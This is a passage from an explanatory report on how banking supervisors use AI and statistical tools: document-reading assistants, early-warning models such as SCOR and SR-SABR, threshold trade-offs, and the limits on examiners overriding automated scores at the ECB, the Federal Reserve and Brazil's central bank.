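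The SSM Cockpit, introduced in the previous section, is meant to bring these tools together. Having documents and data in one place could help an examiner catch errors, for instance by comparing Athena's summary of the board paper with the loan figures in Agora. This comparison would be less useful if both drew on the same mistaken submission from the bank.

The ECB's newsletter and Central Banking's profile describe benefits such as less manual work and faster, more consistent analysis, but neither gives figures for precision, recall or translation errors. The profile also relies on quotations from ECB staff and accompanied an award, so it is a better source for what Athena was built to do than for how well it works.

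### Rulebooks, prototypes and bank documents

National authorities are building similar tools, but many search the authority's own rules. At the ECB's 2026 conference, Finland's supervisor was due to present an agentic tool for navigating regulation. Rules are easier to search than banks' papers because the authority has clean copies, knows which version is in force and can often say which answer is correct. A chatbot that does well on the rulebook could therefore still perform badly on a bank's minutes.

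Some tools that read bank documents began as prototypes at a hackathon in June 2024, where more than 50 people from 15 institutions worked for three and a half days (Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues, 2025, *Gen AI in action*). The team from the Philippine central bank developed an assistant called AIHAS, meant to answer examiners' questions and check bank documents against the rules. Another team worked on a system to summarise banks' financial reports. Hoffmann and colleagues list accuracy and reliability among the challenges ahead, but they report no test of the prototypes.

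An ECB official told Central Banking that the ECB constantly exchanged views on developments in language tools with the Federal Reserve Board, the Bank of England and Brazil's central bank. Central Banking's profile does not describe the tools those authorities use.

### The board-minutes analyser that missed the main ideas

The most detailed account of a failed document tool comes from Prenio's 2024 interviews. One authority built a tool to analyse the minutes of banks' boards as an aid to reviewing the boards' culture and behaviour. The tool did not capture the minutes' main ideas, and examiners never used it regularly.

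The developers had little data to train the tool on, only two and a half years of minutes in varying formats from a limited number of institutions. The tool also depended on keywords, which were hard to choose because the same word could have different meanings in the local language. English has the same problem on a smaller scale. A search for "exposure" in a bank's minutes could return one discussion of loans to property developers and another of bad publicity.

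Board culture is also hard to assess by keyword search. An examiner might want to know whether directors challenged the chief executive's plan to lend more against offices. The minutes could record such a challenge as "a discussion followed" and use the word "challenge" only for difficult market conditions. A keyword tool searching for "challenge" would return the passage about market conditions and miss the directors' objections.

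The tool had no interface for examiners, so an examiner who suspected that a keyword was too narrow couldn't just change it and try again. Examiners had to take the minutes to a data analytics unit outside the supervision department, which ran the tool and sent back the results.

A year later, Prenio's survey found an authority developing a tool that uses a large language model to analyse board minutes. The tool is meant to show how far each director dominates the discussion, which topics the board covers and how much opinions differ. It is also meant to assess the bank's reputational risk from these discussions and compare minutes over time. The authority's main concern at that point was keeping the sensitive minutes secure.

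A language model should cope better with words with several meanings, because it takes the surrounding text into account. It also needs fewer examples from the authority, since its developers have already trained it on large amounts of other text. But it still works from the minutes, a summary written by someone at the bank and usually approved by the board. If the secretary left out an argument or didn't record who spoke, the model can't reliably reconstruct the discussion. An examiner who wants to know how it went would have to ask the directors or attend a meeting.

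## How do early-warning models decide which banks to flag?

An early-warning model uses figures from a bank's regulatory reports to estimate the chance that the bank will fail or that examiners will downgrade it. To build one, developers choose an outcome to predict, select financial ratios, and fit a formula to past data. They then use the formula to estimate a probability for each bank, and set a threshold above which a bank gets a flag.

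### Choosing an outcome

Bank failures are easy to record but rare, so a model of failures has few examples to learn from. Downgrades are more common and usually come earlier, when the authority has more time to act. But a downgrade is an examiner's judgement, so a model trained on downgrades learns what examiners have penalised in the past. If they have long overlooked some weakness, the model can't learn to flag it from their ratings.

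The FDIC developed SCOR (Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating) in the late 1990s to predict rating downgrades. *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003) explains that the model identifies banks rated 1 or 2 that are likely to receive a 3 or worse at their next examination. Banks rated 3 or worse are examined more often, pay higher deposit insurance premiums and may face legal restrictions. The FDIC already monitors these banks intensively, so it gains little from a forecast that they will get worse.

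### Selecting the ratios

Models mostly use ratios because they make large and small banks comparable. SCOR has 12, all taken from the Call Report, the financial report that US banks file every quarter. Each is a percentage of the bank's total assets:

- **Capital:** equity
- **Loan quality:** loans 30–89 days overdue, loans at least 90 days overdue, loans on which the bank no longer accrues interest, foreclosed property, loan-loss reserves, loans written off, and new provisions for losses
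- **Earnings:** income before tax
- **Liquidity:** volatile liabilities, liquid assets, and loans plus long-term securities

None of these ratios measures management directly. SCOR's predecessor, CAEL, rated capital, assets, earnings and liquidity but left out management because the FDIC could not readily tie management quality to any financial ratio.

Developers who test enough ratios will find some that match past downgrades by coincidence. In an example from Collier and colleagues, banks with many left-handed tellers might happen to have had poor ratings. To avoid this, SCOR's developers started with ratios drawn from research on bank failures and from examiners' suggestions. They then used a statistical procedure to drop any ratio without a consistent link to ratings.

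They also removed dividends, which an earlier version had included. Supervisors commonly restrict dividends at troubled banks, so a low dividend may show only that supervisors have already found the problem.

### From ratios to a probability

Many early-warning models use logistic regression, which turns a bank's ratios into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

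- p is the estimated probability of the outcome, such as a downgrade within a year.
- x₁ to xₖ are the bank's ratios, and k is the number of ratios.
- b₁ to bₖ are coefficients, which set how much each ratio raises or lowers the score.
- b₀ is a constant, the score of a bank whose ratios are all zero.
- z is the total score, which can be any number.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718. The formula uses it to convert z into a number between 0 and 1.

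Software fits the model using each bank's past ratios and a record of what happened to the bank next. It calculates the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

Suppose a model uses only equity and overdue loans, both as percentages of assets, and its fitted score is z = −2 − 0.25 × equity + 0.6 × overdue loans. Last year the office lender from the first section had equity of 10% and overdue loans of 1%. Its score was −3.9, which gives a probability of 2%. This year its equity is 8% and its overdue loans are 5%, so the score is −1 and the probability is 27%.

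If the bank had hidden the problem by extending its weak loans, as in the earlier example of an omission error, only 1% might have been overdue and the model would have estimated a probability of 3%.

SCOR estimates a probability for each of the five possible CAMELS ratings a bank could receive next. For one hypothetical bank, Collier and colleagues report a 55% chance of a 2, 36.5% of a 3, 4.9% of a 4, 3.2% of a 1 and 0.4% of a 5.

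If this bank is now rated 1 or 2, its probability of a downgrade to 3 or worse is 36.5 + 4.9 + 0.4, or 41.8%. The FDIC's threshold was 35%, so the bank would be flagged even though its most likely next rating is a 2. An examiner would be wrong to read the flag as meaning that a downgrade is more likely than not.

SCOR's developers assumed that the ratios most closely linked to ratings over the past year would remain so over the next. For a forecast based on June 2003 data, the system compared ratios from June 2002 with ratings from the following 12 months. Collier and colleagues wrote that the method could be seen as "an attempt to read examiners' minds". The FDIC re-estimated the coefficients every quarter, so they could reflect changes in how examiners rated banks, but only after a delay.

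### Setting the threshold

Whether a bank gets a flag depends on the model's probability and on the threshold the agency sets. At the FDIC, case managers had to review every flagged bank. The agency set the threshold at 35% because case managers had limited time, and Collier and colleagues note that the FDIC could easily change it if a recession produced too many flags.

In a hypothetical example, 40 of 4,000 banks are in trouble. At a given threshold, the model correctly flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

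| | In trouble | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 396 | 428 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 3,564 | 3,572 |
| Total | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

Only 32 of the 428 flagged banks, or 7.5%, are in trouble. Most flags are wrong because sound banks are so common that the 10% of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the troubled banks. The model is still useful, since a flagged bank is more than seven times as likely to be in trouble as the average bank.

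"False-alarm rate" can therefore mean either the share of sound banks that the model flags, which is 10%, or the share of flagged banks that later prove sound, which is 92.5%. Collier and colleagues use the second definition, but they also write that flagging every bank would produce an error rate of 100%, which is true only under the first. With 40 troubled banks among 4,000, the rate under the second definition would be 99%.

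A lower threshold catches more troubled banks but also flags more banks that are sound. The table shows invented results for the same 4,000 banks at four thresholds. The second row is the example above.

| Threshold | Troubled banks caught | Troubled banks missed | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 38 | 2 | 990 | 1,028 | 3.7% |
| Low | 32 | 8 | 396 | 428 | 7.5% |
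| High | 24 | 16 | 119 | 143 | 16.8% |
| Very high | 16 | 24 | 40 | 56 | 28.6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to low finds eight more troubled banks but requires 285 more reviews, or about 36 for each additional bank found. Lowering it further to very low finds another six, with 100 more reviews needed for each.

An authority could choose a threshold by comparing the costs of the two errors. Let p be the estimated probability that a bank is troubled, M the cost of missing a troubled bank, and F the cost of reviewing a sound one. Flagging a bank is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If missing a troubled bank costs 20 times as much as reviewing a sound one, the authority should flag every bank with a probability above 1/21, or about 5%.

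By this formula, a 35% threshold makes sense only if a missed downgrade is about twice as bad as a needless review. That ratio seems low, although a missed downgrade is much less serious than a missed failure. According to Collier and colleagues, the harm from a missed downgrade is a delay in supervising the bank more closely. The FDIC based its threshold on staff time rather than this formula, so 35% may reflect how many reviews it could handle more than how it weighed missed downgrades.

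Needless reviews take up staff time. Collier and colleagues also warn that such reviews undermine the system's credibility, leaving case managers with "little reason to be conscientious about reviews", though they offer no measurements of this effect.

The share of correct flags also depends on how many banks are in trouble. Suppose a recession raises the number in the example from 40 to 200, while the model still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It now raises 540 flags, of which 160 (30%) are right. The flags seem much more trustworthy, but the model now misses 40 troubled banks, up from 8.

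### How well SCOR performed

SCOR's developers judged it on recall (the share of downgrades it identified in advance) and precision (the share of flagged banks that examiners later downgraded). They focused on downgrades four to six months after each Call Report's date because supervisors could not see a forecast until 60 days after that date.

SCOR became less accurate the further ahead it forecast, but Collier and colleagues report that at 16 to 18 months it was at least seven times better than a random guess. Most of its flags could still have been wrong. If examiners downgraded 2% of banks, for example, a random flag would be right 2% of the time, and one seven times better would be right 14% of the time.

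These tests also overstate how much SCOR added to what the FDIC already knew. They count any downgrade the model identified in advance as a success, but case managers have other information and often know about a problem before an examination begins. To measure what SCOR added, the FDIC would have needed a record of what each case manager believed before seeing the flag. Collier and colleagues say that those beliefs are impossible to establish afterwards.

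### The Federal Reserve's models

In 1994, the Federal Reserve introduced its own two models, called SEER (System to Estimate Examination Ratings), to predict examination ratings and bank failure. According to Collier and colleagues, the SEER ratings model was very similar to SCOR but also used a bank's past CAMELS ratings.

By 2004 the Federal Reserve wanted models that took more account of banks' newer activities and were easier for examiners to interpret. It announced a replacement, SR-SABR, in a letter to its regional Reserve Banks, *Enhancements to the System's Off-Site Bank Surveillance Program* (2006). The name stands for Supervision and Regulation Statistical Assessment of Bank Risk. The letter describes three models:

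- Two models estimate the chance that a bank would receive an adverse rating if examiners visited it in the next quarter. One covers banks rated 1 or 2, and the other covers banks rated 3 to 5. They use seven financial variables and seven supervisory ones that had helped to explain adverse ratings over the previous three years.
- The viability model estimates the chance that a bank will fail or become critically short of capital within two years. The Federal Reserve kept this model from SEER. It uses 11 financial variables, and developers fitted it to the many banks that failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

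The rating models could therefore reflect recent examinations, while the viability model relied on much older failures. Older data may be the only practical choice, since few banks fail in a quiet decade, but the ratios that predicted those failures may not predict the next ones.

SR-SABR combines a bank's CAMELS rating with a letter grade of A, B, C, D or F. The letter shows how the bank compares with others in the same rating class, with banks rated 1 and 2 grouped into a single class. A 1F bank, for example, has the best possible rating from examiners but looks among the weakest of all banks rated 1 or 2. A 4A bank looks strong only compared with other banks rated 4.

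Each bank receives one grade from a model of downgrade risk and another from a model of failure risk. The overall grade is the worse of the two, according to the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2026). Using the worse grade reduces the risk of missing a troubled bank but increases false alarms. If each model wrongly flagged 10% of sound banks and the errors were unrelated, the two together would wrongly flag 19%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the models use some of the same reports and would often wrongly flag the same banks.

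A bank goes on a Watch List if examiners rated it satisfactory but the model gives it a D or F. Staff review the list and receive a schedule of risk factors, which shows the indicators that made a bank look strong or weak. Under the 2006 letter, staff could also add banks for other reasons, such as rapid growth.

SR-SABR is still in use. The Federal Reserve (2015) kept it when it revised its surveillance programme and added a similar model, HC-SABR, for companies that own banks. The *Commercial Bank Examination Manual*, with pages revised as recently as February 2026, describes SR-SABR as the model behind the Watch List. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Policy and Guidance Topics* still listed the 2015 programme as current policy.

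It is less clear whether the FDIC still uses SCOR. By the end of the 2000s, SCOR and two related systems produced the FDIC's quarterly list of banks for off-site review. The agency's inspector general reported that financial models still generated this list in 2022 (FDIC OIG, 2022), but SCOR may no longer be one of them.

| Model | Authority | Outcome | Inputs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEER | Federal Reserve | Examination rating; failure | Financial ratios and past CAMELS ratings | Replaced, but its failure model continued in SR-SABR |
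| SR-SABR | Federal Reserve | Adverse rating; failure or critical shortage of capital | In 2006, 14 variables for ratings and 11 for viability | In use |
| SCOR | FDIC | Downgrade from 1 or 2 to 3 or worse | 12 financial ratios | Uncertain |

The letters that introduced SR-SABR and confirmed its use give no error rates. Staff back-test the model's forecasts against actual outcomes every quarter, but independent checks have been less thorough. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's report *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model Risk Management Processes* (2022), only two of the 11 models in the SABR and BETR families had been through both an internal committee's review and independent validation by July 2022. Another two had passed only the committee's review, and seven had been through neither.

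The committee's members were volunteers with other main duties, and they had a backlog of models that were older than the committee. The inspector general also found it was not always clear whether users had been told that a model had not been validated. An unvalidated model may still be accurate, but examiners who don't know it is unvalidated have less reason to question its output. The Federal Reserve accepted the recommendations and planned to act on them during 2023.

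### Predicting particular risks

The newer BETR (Bank Exams Tailored to Risk) models have a different purpose, which is to help examiners plan how much work to do. They rate separate risks at a bank, such as credit and liquidity, as low, moderate or high. The Federal Reserve applied them to the state-chartered banks it supervises that have less than $100 billion in assets (*Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR)*, 2019).

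The outcomes are also different. The models estimate the chance of a poor result, typically over 12 to 24 months and under unfavourable market conditions. Bondarenko, Henderson and Nankivel (2020), in *Improved Risk Identification Helps Tailor Examinations to Banks' Risk Levels*, give the example of a bank whose Texas ratio is among the worst 10% of all commercial banks. The Texas ratio compares a bank's bad loans and foreclosed property with the capital and reserves available to absorb losses:

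Texas ratio = (nonperforming loans + foreclosed property) / (tangible equity + loan-loss allowance)

This choice of outcome avoids the shortage of examples, because 10% of banks are in the worst 10% every quarter. It also makes flags look more accurate. If a model caught 80% of these banks and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, 47% of its flags would be right, compared with 7.5% in the earlier example. But in a good year, a bank can be in the worst 10% and still be quite sound.

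Bondarenko and colleagues compare BETR's results for small banks at the end of 2007 and 2018. The median return on assets was about 1.1% in both years, so the banks would have looked equally healthy by this simple measure. But BETR found more cases of high earnings risk in 2007 than in 2018, shortly before many US banks got into serious trouble.

This is encouraging, but Federal Reserve staff calculated the 2007 results later, using current metrics and historical data. BETR did not exist in 2007, so the results are not evidence of what it would have shown examiners then. The *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* says that developers estimate and test these metrics with data from previous banking cycles. They may therefore have used data from the same crisis that the metrics appear to predict.

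### What machine learning changes

Logistic regression adds up the effects of separate ratios, so it can miss problems that arise from a combination of them. Rapid loan growth, for example, may be harmless at a bank with plenty of capital but dangerous at one with little. Developers can add a term for this combination, but they have to identify it first.

A decision tree can find combinations of conditions that point to trouble. It divides past banks with a series of yes-or-no questions, using at each step the question that best separates troubled banks from sound ones. The first question might be whether equity is below 7% of assets. For banks where it is, the next might be whether loans grew by more than 20% in a year. If 30 of the 100 past banks that met both conditions got into trouble, the tree would give a new bank in that group a 30% probability of trouble.

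A single tree can change considerably when developers add or remove a few banks. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging hundreds of trees, each built from a random sample of banks and using random subsets of the ratios. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting errors in the earlier ones.

Tree-based models can fit more complicated patterns than logistic regression can, including ones that exist only by chance. The risk of fitting chance patterns is greater when the data include few troubled banks. To be fair, models should therefore be tested on banks and years that were not used to build them. Splitting the banks at random is not enough, because the same crisis would appear in both halves. A stricter test would, for example, fit both models to data up to 2006 and compare their forecasts for 2007 to 2010.

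Tree-based models are also harder to explain. In the invented two-ratio model, the office lender's score rose by 2.9 in a year, with 2.4 coming from overdue loans and 0.5 from lower equity, so an examiner can see which part of the bank to look at first. The score from a forest of 500 trees can't be broken down as simply.

Developers often use Shapley values to show how much each ratio contributed to a model's estimate. The method adds the ratios to the calculation in different orders and averages how much each one changes the estimate. The result might show that overdue loans raised the estimate for a bank by 12 percentage points. But if overdue loans and loss provisions usually rise together, the method can divide credit between them somewhat arbitrarily. It also explains only how the model reached its estimate, so it can't show whether the estimate is right.

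Early-warning systems could be hard to explain long before machine learning. CAEL, which the FDIC developed in the mid-1980s, combined ratios with a complicated system of weights chosen by experienced examiners. It could flag a bank without making clear which ratios were responsible, and SCOR's developers set out to fix this. An authority that replaces a simple statistical model with a forest of decision trees may bring the problem back, so the gain in accuracy would have to be large enough to justify the change.

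The Federal Reserve's surveillance algorithms now range from simple rules to financial models and machine learning, according to its manual. The manual does not specify which flags rely on machine learning.

### Finding misclassified loans

Machine learning can also flag individual loans. The loan-classification tool from Prenio's interviews, for example, checks lenders' classifications against expected losses. The authority that uses it calls it critical because one unit supervises many small banks and non-bank lenders and could not check all their loans by hand.

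Prenio does not explain which algorithm the tool uses, but the idea of expected loss suggests how such a tool could work:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost after default × amount owed

Suppose a lender has put a €1 million loan in a class where borrowers normally have a 2% chance of default. If the lender would lose 40% of the money after a default, the expected loss is €8,000. A model trained on similar loans estimates the chance of default at 10%, which raises the expected loss to €40,000. The tool flags the loan because the lender's classification implies a much smaller loss than the model's estimate. An examiner then has to find out whether the lender has made a mistake or has information that was not included in the model, such as a guarantee.

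This kind of tool has some advantages over a model that flags whole banks. Even a small authority may supervise hundreds of thousands of loans, so developers have far more examples to work with. Misclassified loans may also be more common than troubled banks. If 5% of loans were in the wrong class and the tool had the same error rates as the model in the 4,000-bank example, 30% of its flags would be right.

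However, the tool needs detailed data on each loan, which many authorities do not collect. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025), reports that many supervisors use fixed reporting templates that are not detailed enough to trace the cause of a trend. It argues that AI will bring very little benefit unless authorities collect more detailed data.

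Developers also need examples of loans whose correct class they know. If these come from past examinations, the tool will learn any mistakes examiners made consistently. Later defaults are a more independent check, but they take time to appear, and a loan that was correctly judged sound can still default.

Random samples are still useful alongside a tool that flags suspicious loans, because they let examiners estimate how many loans in the portfolio are misclassified, including those no tool would flag. If examiners find 15 errors in a random sample of 300 loans, they can estimate that about 5% of the portfolio is misclassified. They can't make the same estimate from 15 errors among 300 flagged loans, because the tool selected those loans for looking suspicious.

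## How much room do the rules leave an examiner to depart from a score?

Some authorities use a tool's output only to decide where examiners should look. Others make it the starting point for a bank's score, and at least one lets software make a decision itself. The table compares four arrangements by what the tool determines, what staff can change and how much work it takes to disagree with the tool.

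| Arrangement | What the tool fixes | What staff may change | What disagreement costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB's SREP scores | The starting score | The score, within limits | Written reasons and a consistency review |
| Federal Reserve's Watch List | Which banks staff must review | The bank's rating; staff can also add banks to the list | A review of each flagged bank |
| Brazil's risk rating | A rating from a standard method | Unclear | Unclear |
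| AI agent for applications | Whether an application goes back to the applicant, on to an examiner or straight to approval | The outcome of applications the agent forwards | Unclear |

### Constrained judgement at the ECB

In its Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), the ECB scores banks from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). Dahlgren, Himino and colleagues (2023) describe three phases in *Assessment of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process*: the supervisory team gathers data, an automated process turns a fixed list of indicators into an "anchoring" score, and the team adjusts that score to reflect what it knows about the bank.

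The ECB calls this "constrained judgement" because the team can move the score only so far. According to Bobeică and Oprică, in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, a 2026 ECB working paper, the team can improve the score by one notch or worsen it by two. On the four-grade scale, this leaves the following options:

| Automatic score | Scores the team may give |
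|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 |

The limits rule out only four of the 12 possible changes, and three of those four would make the bank look safer. If a bank gets a 2 from the data and the team finds a serious problem, the team can change the score directly to the worst grade. But if a sound bank gets a 4 by mistake, the team can't improve the score beyond 3. The limits therefore leave more room to correct a missed problem than a false alarm.

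Bobeică and Oprică take these limits from a 2015 ECB text that refers to whole grades. The ECB has since added plus and minus qualifiers to grades 2 and 3, and it is unclear whether a move from 2 to 2− counts as a full notch.

The overall score starts from a simple average of the scores for business model, governance, capital and liquidity. Suppose the office lender from the first section scores 2 for business model, 3 for governance, 2 for capital and 1 for liquidity. Its automatic overall score is (2 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4, or 2, because the good liquidity score offsets the poor governance score.

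The team knows the directors have no plan for the office loans that will be hard to refinance, so it can give the bank a 3, or even a 4 if it thinks the bank's survival is in doubt. If it thought the automatic score was too harsh, it could give the bank a 1.

Bobeică and Oprică explain that an average may need correcting because it treats the four elements as perfect substitutes, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The average also leaves out the way risks can make each other worse. At the office lender, poor governance makes the refinancing problem more dangerous because nobody is dealing with it, but the average counts the two separately.

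Teams also use judgement at lower levels of the assessment. The office lender keeps extending its weak loans, so few are in arrears, and the data might produce an automatic credit risk score of 1. After an inspection finds the extensions, the team could change that score to 3. The credit risk score informs the capital score, which the team can also adjust before adjusting the overall score. Together, these adjustments give a team considerably more room than one notch up or two down.

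Supervisory teams do use their room to depart from a score. Bobeică and Oprică attribute 41% of the average improvement in overall scores between 2017 and 2024, and 47% of the average deterioration, to changes in judgement. These figures exclude 2020, when the ECB simplified the process because of the pandemic, and cover only judgement applied to the overall score.

### What it costs to depart from the automatic score

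A team records its assessment and the scores it chose in IMAS, the ECB's supervision platform. Specialists outside the team, known as the second line of defence, then compare the results with those of similar banks and check them for consistency. The bank can respond to the draft, and the ECB's Supervisory Board approves the outcome. Every SREP assessment goes through these steps, but a team that has adjusted a score presumably has more to explain.

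At the time of Dahlgren and colleagues' assessment, teams set an extra capital requirement for each bank and divided it among the bank's risks. They began the division with the bank's own estimates and had to justify any departure from them. Their justifications varied widely, which led to repeated exchanges with the second line. More than two thirds of all the second line's findings concerned this step.

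Dahlgren and colleagues concluded that the final breakdown seemed to follow the banks' estimates, although supervisors could not fully rely on them. These starting figures came from banks rather than a tool, but examiners could follow an automatic score in the same way if defending a different score took much longer than accepting it.

### The 2023 assessment and its criticisms

The ECB commissioned the assessment from Sarah Dahlgren, Ryozo Himino, Fernando Restoy and Carolyn Rogers. Over seven months they held more than 70 meetings, had access to over 85 documents, and surveyed banks and supervisory staff.

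A number of the people consulted found the scoring process "excessively mechanistic". They thought teams concentrated on following the method and ticking every box, and had little time or incentive for other analysis. Scores also clustered around 2 and 3 and changed little from year to year, even when a bank's risks or controls changed.

Dahlgren and colleagues did not fully endorse these criticisms, because the ECB had already begun to give teams more flexibility. But they agreed that the list of required checks appeared excessive. They also thought the scores might be slow to change partly because the criteria relied so heavily on slow-moving indicators.

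They found no evidence that the ECB gave favourable scores to banks that later failed. This is reassuring, but it probably rests on few cases, since the ECB directly supervises only about 110 banks. It is also little evidence that the scores distinguish well among the many banks in the middle of the range.

Some of the rigidity came from the IMAS software rather than the scoring rules. When the ECB gave teams more freedom, they couldn't use it until developers had updated IMAS. At the time of the assessment, the ECB was introducing a plan to let teams concentrate on each bank's main risks, but they still had to fill in IMAS templates for every risk area. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended adapting IMAS to supervisors' needs rather than the other way around.

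Dahlgren and colleagues reported that concerns about legal challenges and personal liability also limited how far the SREP could concentrate on the most important risks. Letting examiners depart further from a score would help little if they expected to be blamed for doing so. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that the ECB define how much risk it was willing to accept and train staff with examples of decisions it had supported.

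They also proposed that scores reflect a bank's ability to fix the problems supervisors had found, rather than the risk to its viability. One aim was to encourage teams to use the top grade, 1. That grade currently implies that the bank is safe, which could embarrass supervisors if the bank later got into trouble.

### What the reform changed

The ECB welcomed the recommendations and planned to use them in a review of its supervisory processes (ECB, 2023). In 2024 it decided on reforms to the SREP, which it was due to complete in 2026. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) describes changes that give teams more discretion in some parts of the process and less in others.

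Supervisory teams gained discretion over what to examine. They used to assess every risk at every bank each year. Under an approach introduced in 2023, they carry out a core assessment annually and choose which other risks to review over several years. Since July 2025, they have also spent less time following up minor findings. Banks certify the fixes, and supervisors check a sample of the evidence.

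By contrast, teams seem to have lost discretion over the extra capital requirement. Under the old method, a team chose the requirement from a range linked to the weighted average of the bank's risk scores, and then divided it among the risks. From the 2026 cycle, the team sets a separate amount for each risk, within narrower ranges based on the SREP scores. It can still single out a risk so unusual that the score would understate it, and it adjusts the amounts if other capital requirements already cover the same risk.

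The scores probably determine more of the final requirement when the ranges are narrower. A team that disagrees with the data would then have to make its case earlier, when it sets the score.

The limits on changing a score have probably stayed the same. The ECB lists six components of the SREP reform, and none is a change to those limits. Bobeică and Oprică still described the limits as current in 2026. The ECB's list also doesn't include the proposal to base scores on a bank's ability to fix its problems.

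Draft guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which sets common standards for SREP assessments across the EU, also favour judgement. According to the blog banking.vision, they include tables of points to consider when assigning a score, but supervisors should not treat these as a mechanical checklist.

### Watch lists and examination plans at the Federal Reserve

US CAMELS ratings have no automatic starting score like the ECB's. Bobeică and Oprică can measure judgement at the ECB by subtracting the automatic score from the final one, but a similar study of US ratings, which they cite, had to estimate the score a rule would have produced. The Federal Reserve's surveillance models mainly affect which banks get attention and how much.

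Staff must review every bank that the SR-SABR model puts on the Watch List, but the model's grade doesn't change a bank's rating. If a bank rated 2 receives an F because it has grown quickly, staff may conclude that the growth is well managed and leave the rating at 2. The Federal Reserve set out the current surveillance programme in a 2015 supervisory letter, SR 15-16.

The Watch List makes it easier to overlook a missed case than a false alarm. Someone has to review every bank the model flags, and can correct the mistake if the bank is sound. But a troubled bank that the model gives a B isn't reviewed unless staff add it themselves, and they would first need a reason to worry about a bank that looked fine.

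The BETR planning models, which the Federal Reserve introduced in another letter, SR 19-9, also leave room for judgement. Suppose BETR rates the office lender's credit risk as low because few of its loans are overdue. The examiners might then plan to read only a small sample of loan files, but one who knows that local office rents are falling could argue for a larger sample. If nobody does, the examiners are less likely to find the files that would show the rating was too low.

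*Act early or pay later* (Balan, Restoy and Zamil, 2025) describes the same danger in supervisory planning generally. If supervisors wrongly judge an activity to be low-risk, they may assign too few people to it, which affects what they find. An examiner can therefore be completely free to set the final rating but have little evidence for departing from the model's score.

### Rules that stop one strength from hiding a weakness

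An authority can also reduce the need for overrides by changing how it combines scores. Balan and colleagues compared supervision in eight jurisdictions and found that Australia and Canada use a "weakest link" approach, in which a poor score for any component drives the overall rating. Under this approach, the office lender in the ECB example would score 3 overall, the same as its governance score. The ECB's average would give it a 2 unless the team intervened.

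The Federal Reserve's rating system for large bank holding companies, as Balan and colleagues described it in April 2025, rated capital, liquidity, and governance and controls separately, with no overall rating. A company needed at least the second-best of four grades on all three to count as "well managed", so plentiful capital could not make up for poor governance.

China calculates a weighted average of nine components instead. Governance and management quality count for 20%, more than any other component, but less than the 25% that governance receives in the ECB's automatic score, which has only four elements. So a governance problem may not change the result much, even when governance has the largest weight.

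A weakest-link rule gives each component score more influence, because one poor score, even a mistaken one, can lead to a poor overall rating. Suppose that on each of four components, examiners wrongly give 10% of sound banks a poor score. If these mistakes were independent, 34% of sound banks would have at least one mistaken poor score.

The rule also leaves room for judgement. Balan and colleagues note that a poor component score typically depends on how significant supervisors think the weakness is. An examiner who wants to avoid a poor overall rating could therefore treat a governance problem as less significant, without overriding any rule.

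### Brazil's calculated rating and an AI agent

Brazil's central bank goes further than the Federal Reserve in using software to produce a rating. Chiu and Prenio describe a module in its supervision system that calculates each institution's risk rating using a standardised method. Other parts of the system collect documents and display early-warning signals. The system was partly meant to help supervisors use numerical and qualitative information more consistently in their judgements.

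Chiu and Prenio do not explain whether examiners can change the calculated rating, or who would have to agree. Balan and colleagues, who studied Brazil and seven other jurisdictions, report that final decisions on risk assessments rely on expert judgement and committee reviews, and that all eight have checks to validate ratings. So people in Brazil probably have some say after the software calculates a rating, although it isn't clear how much.

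An examiner may have no say at all when software completes a step of the process. The AI agent for applications, described in the first section, is an example. Each of its three possible decisions leaves different people able to notice a mistake:

- **Sent back:** The applicant sees the decision and can revise the application or object. The examiner may not know that the agent has rejected a good application.
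- **Passed on:** The examiner can read the application and reach a different view.
- **Approved:** The applicant has no reason to complain, and an examiner may never see the file.

A wrongful approval is therefore the hardest mistake to catch. Chiu and Prenio write that the agent "initiates or endorses" the next step, so it may sometimes only recommend an approval, which a person then confirms. The difference matters because an examiner can reject a recommendation but might have to reverse an approval that the applicant has already acted on.

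The ECB has also sped up routine applications. Since 2025 it has used a traffic-light system to sort applications, such as those for bank licences, by risk and complexity, so that staff can concentrate on the difficult ones. Senior managers, rather than the Supervisory Board, now adopt more than half of the ECB's supervisory decisions. The sorting may influence how closely staff read an application, but a named official still makes these delegated decisions.

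### The case for tighter rules

The main argument for limiting judgement is consistency. The ECB's supervisory system brought together authorities from many countries with different traditions. Dahlgren and colleagues accept that it needed very detailed methods at first so that supervisors would treat similar banks alike. Without a common starting point, a bank's score could depend on which team supervised it.

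Bobeică and Oprică cite 2014 research by Agarwal and colleagues showing that regulators can apply identical rules inconsistently because their incentives and institutions differ. In their own data, Bobeică and Oprică found some common patterns in how ECB teams used judgement, but most of that judgement remained specific to individual banks. They could not tell how much of this reflected real differences between banks and how much reflected differences between teams. They see this as a reason to keep second-line reviews, which can reduce unjustified variation.

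Limits can also protect against leniency. Examiners may hesitate to give a bad score to a bank they have worked with for years, especially if its managers are likely to contest it. Under the ECB's one-notch limit on improvements, a sympathetic team can't turn a 4 into a 2.

But this protects against leniency only when the data already look bad. If the automatic score is too favourable, a lenient team can leave it alone. The office lender has few overdue loans and a good automatic score, so an examiner can avoid an argument with its managers by keeping that score. A rule that required written reasons only for changes would make keeping it even easier.

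### The case for more discretion

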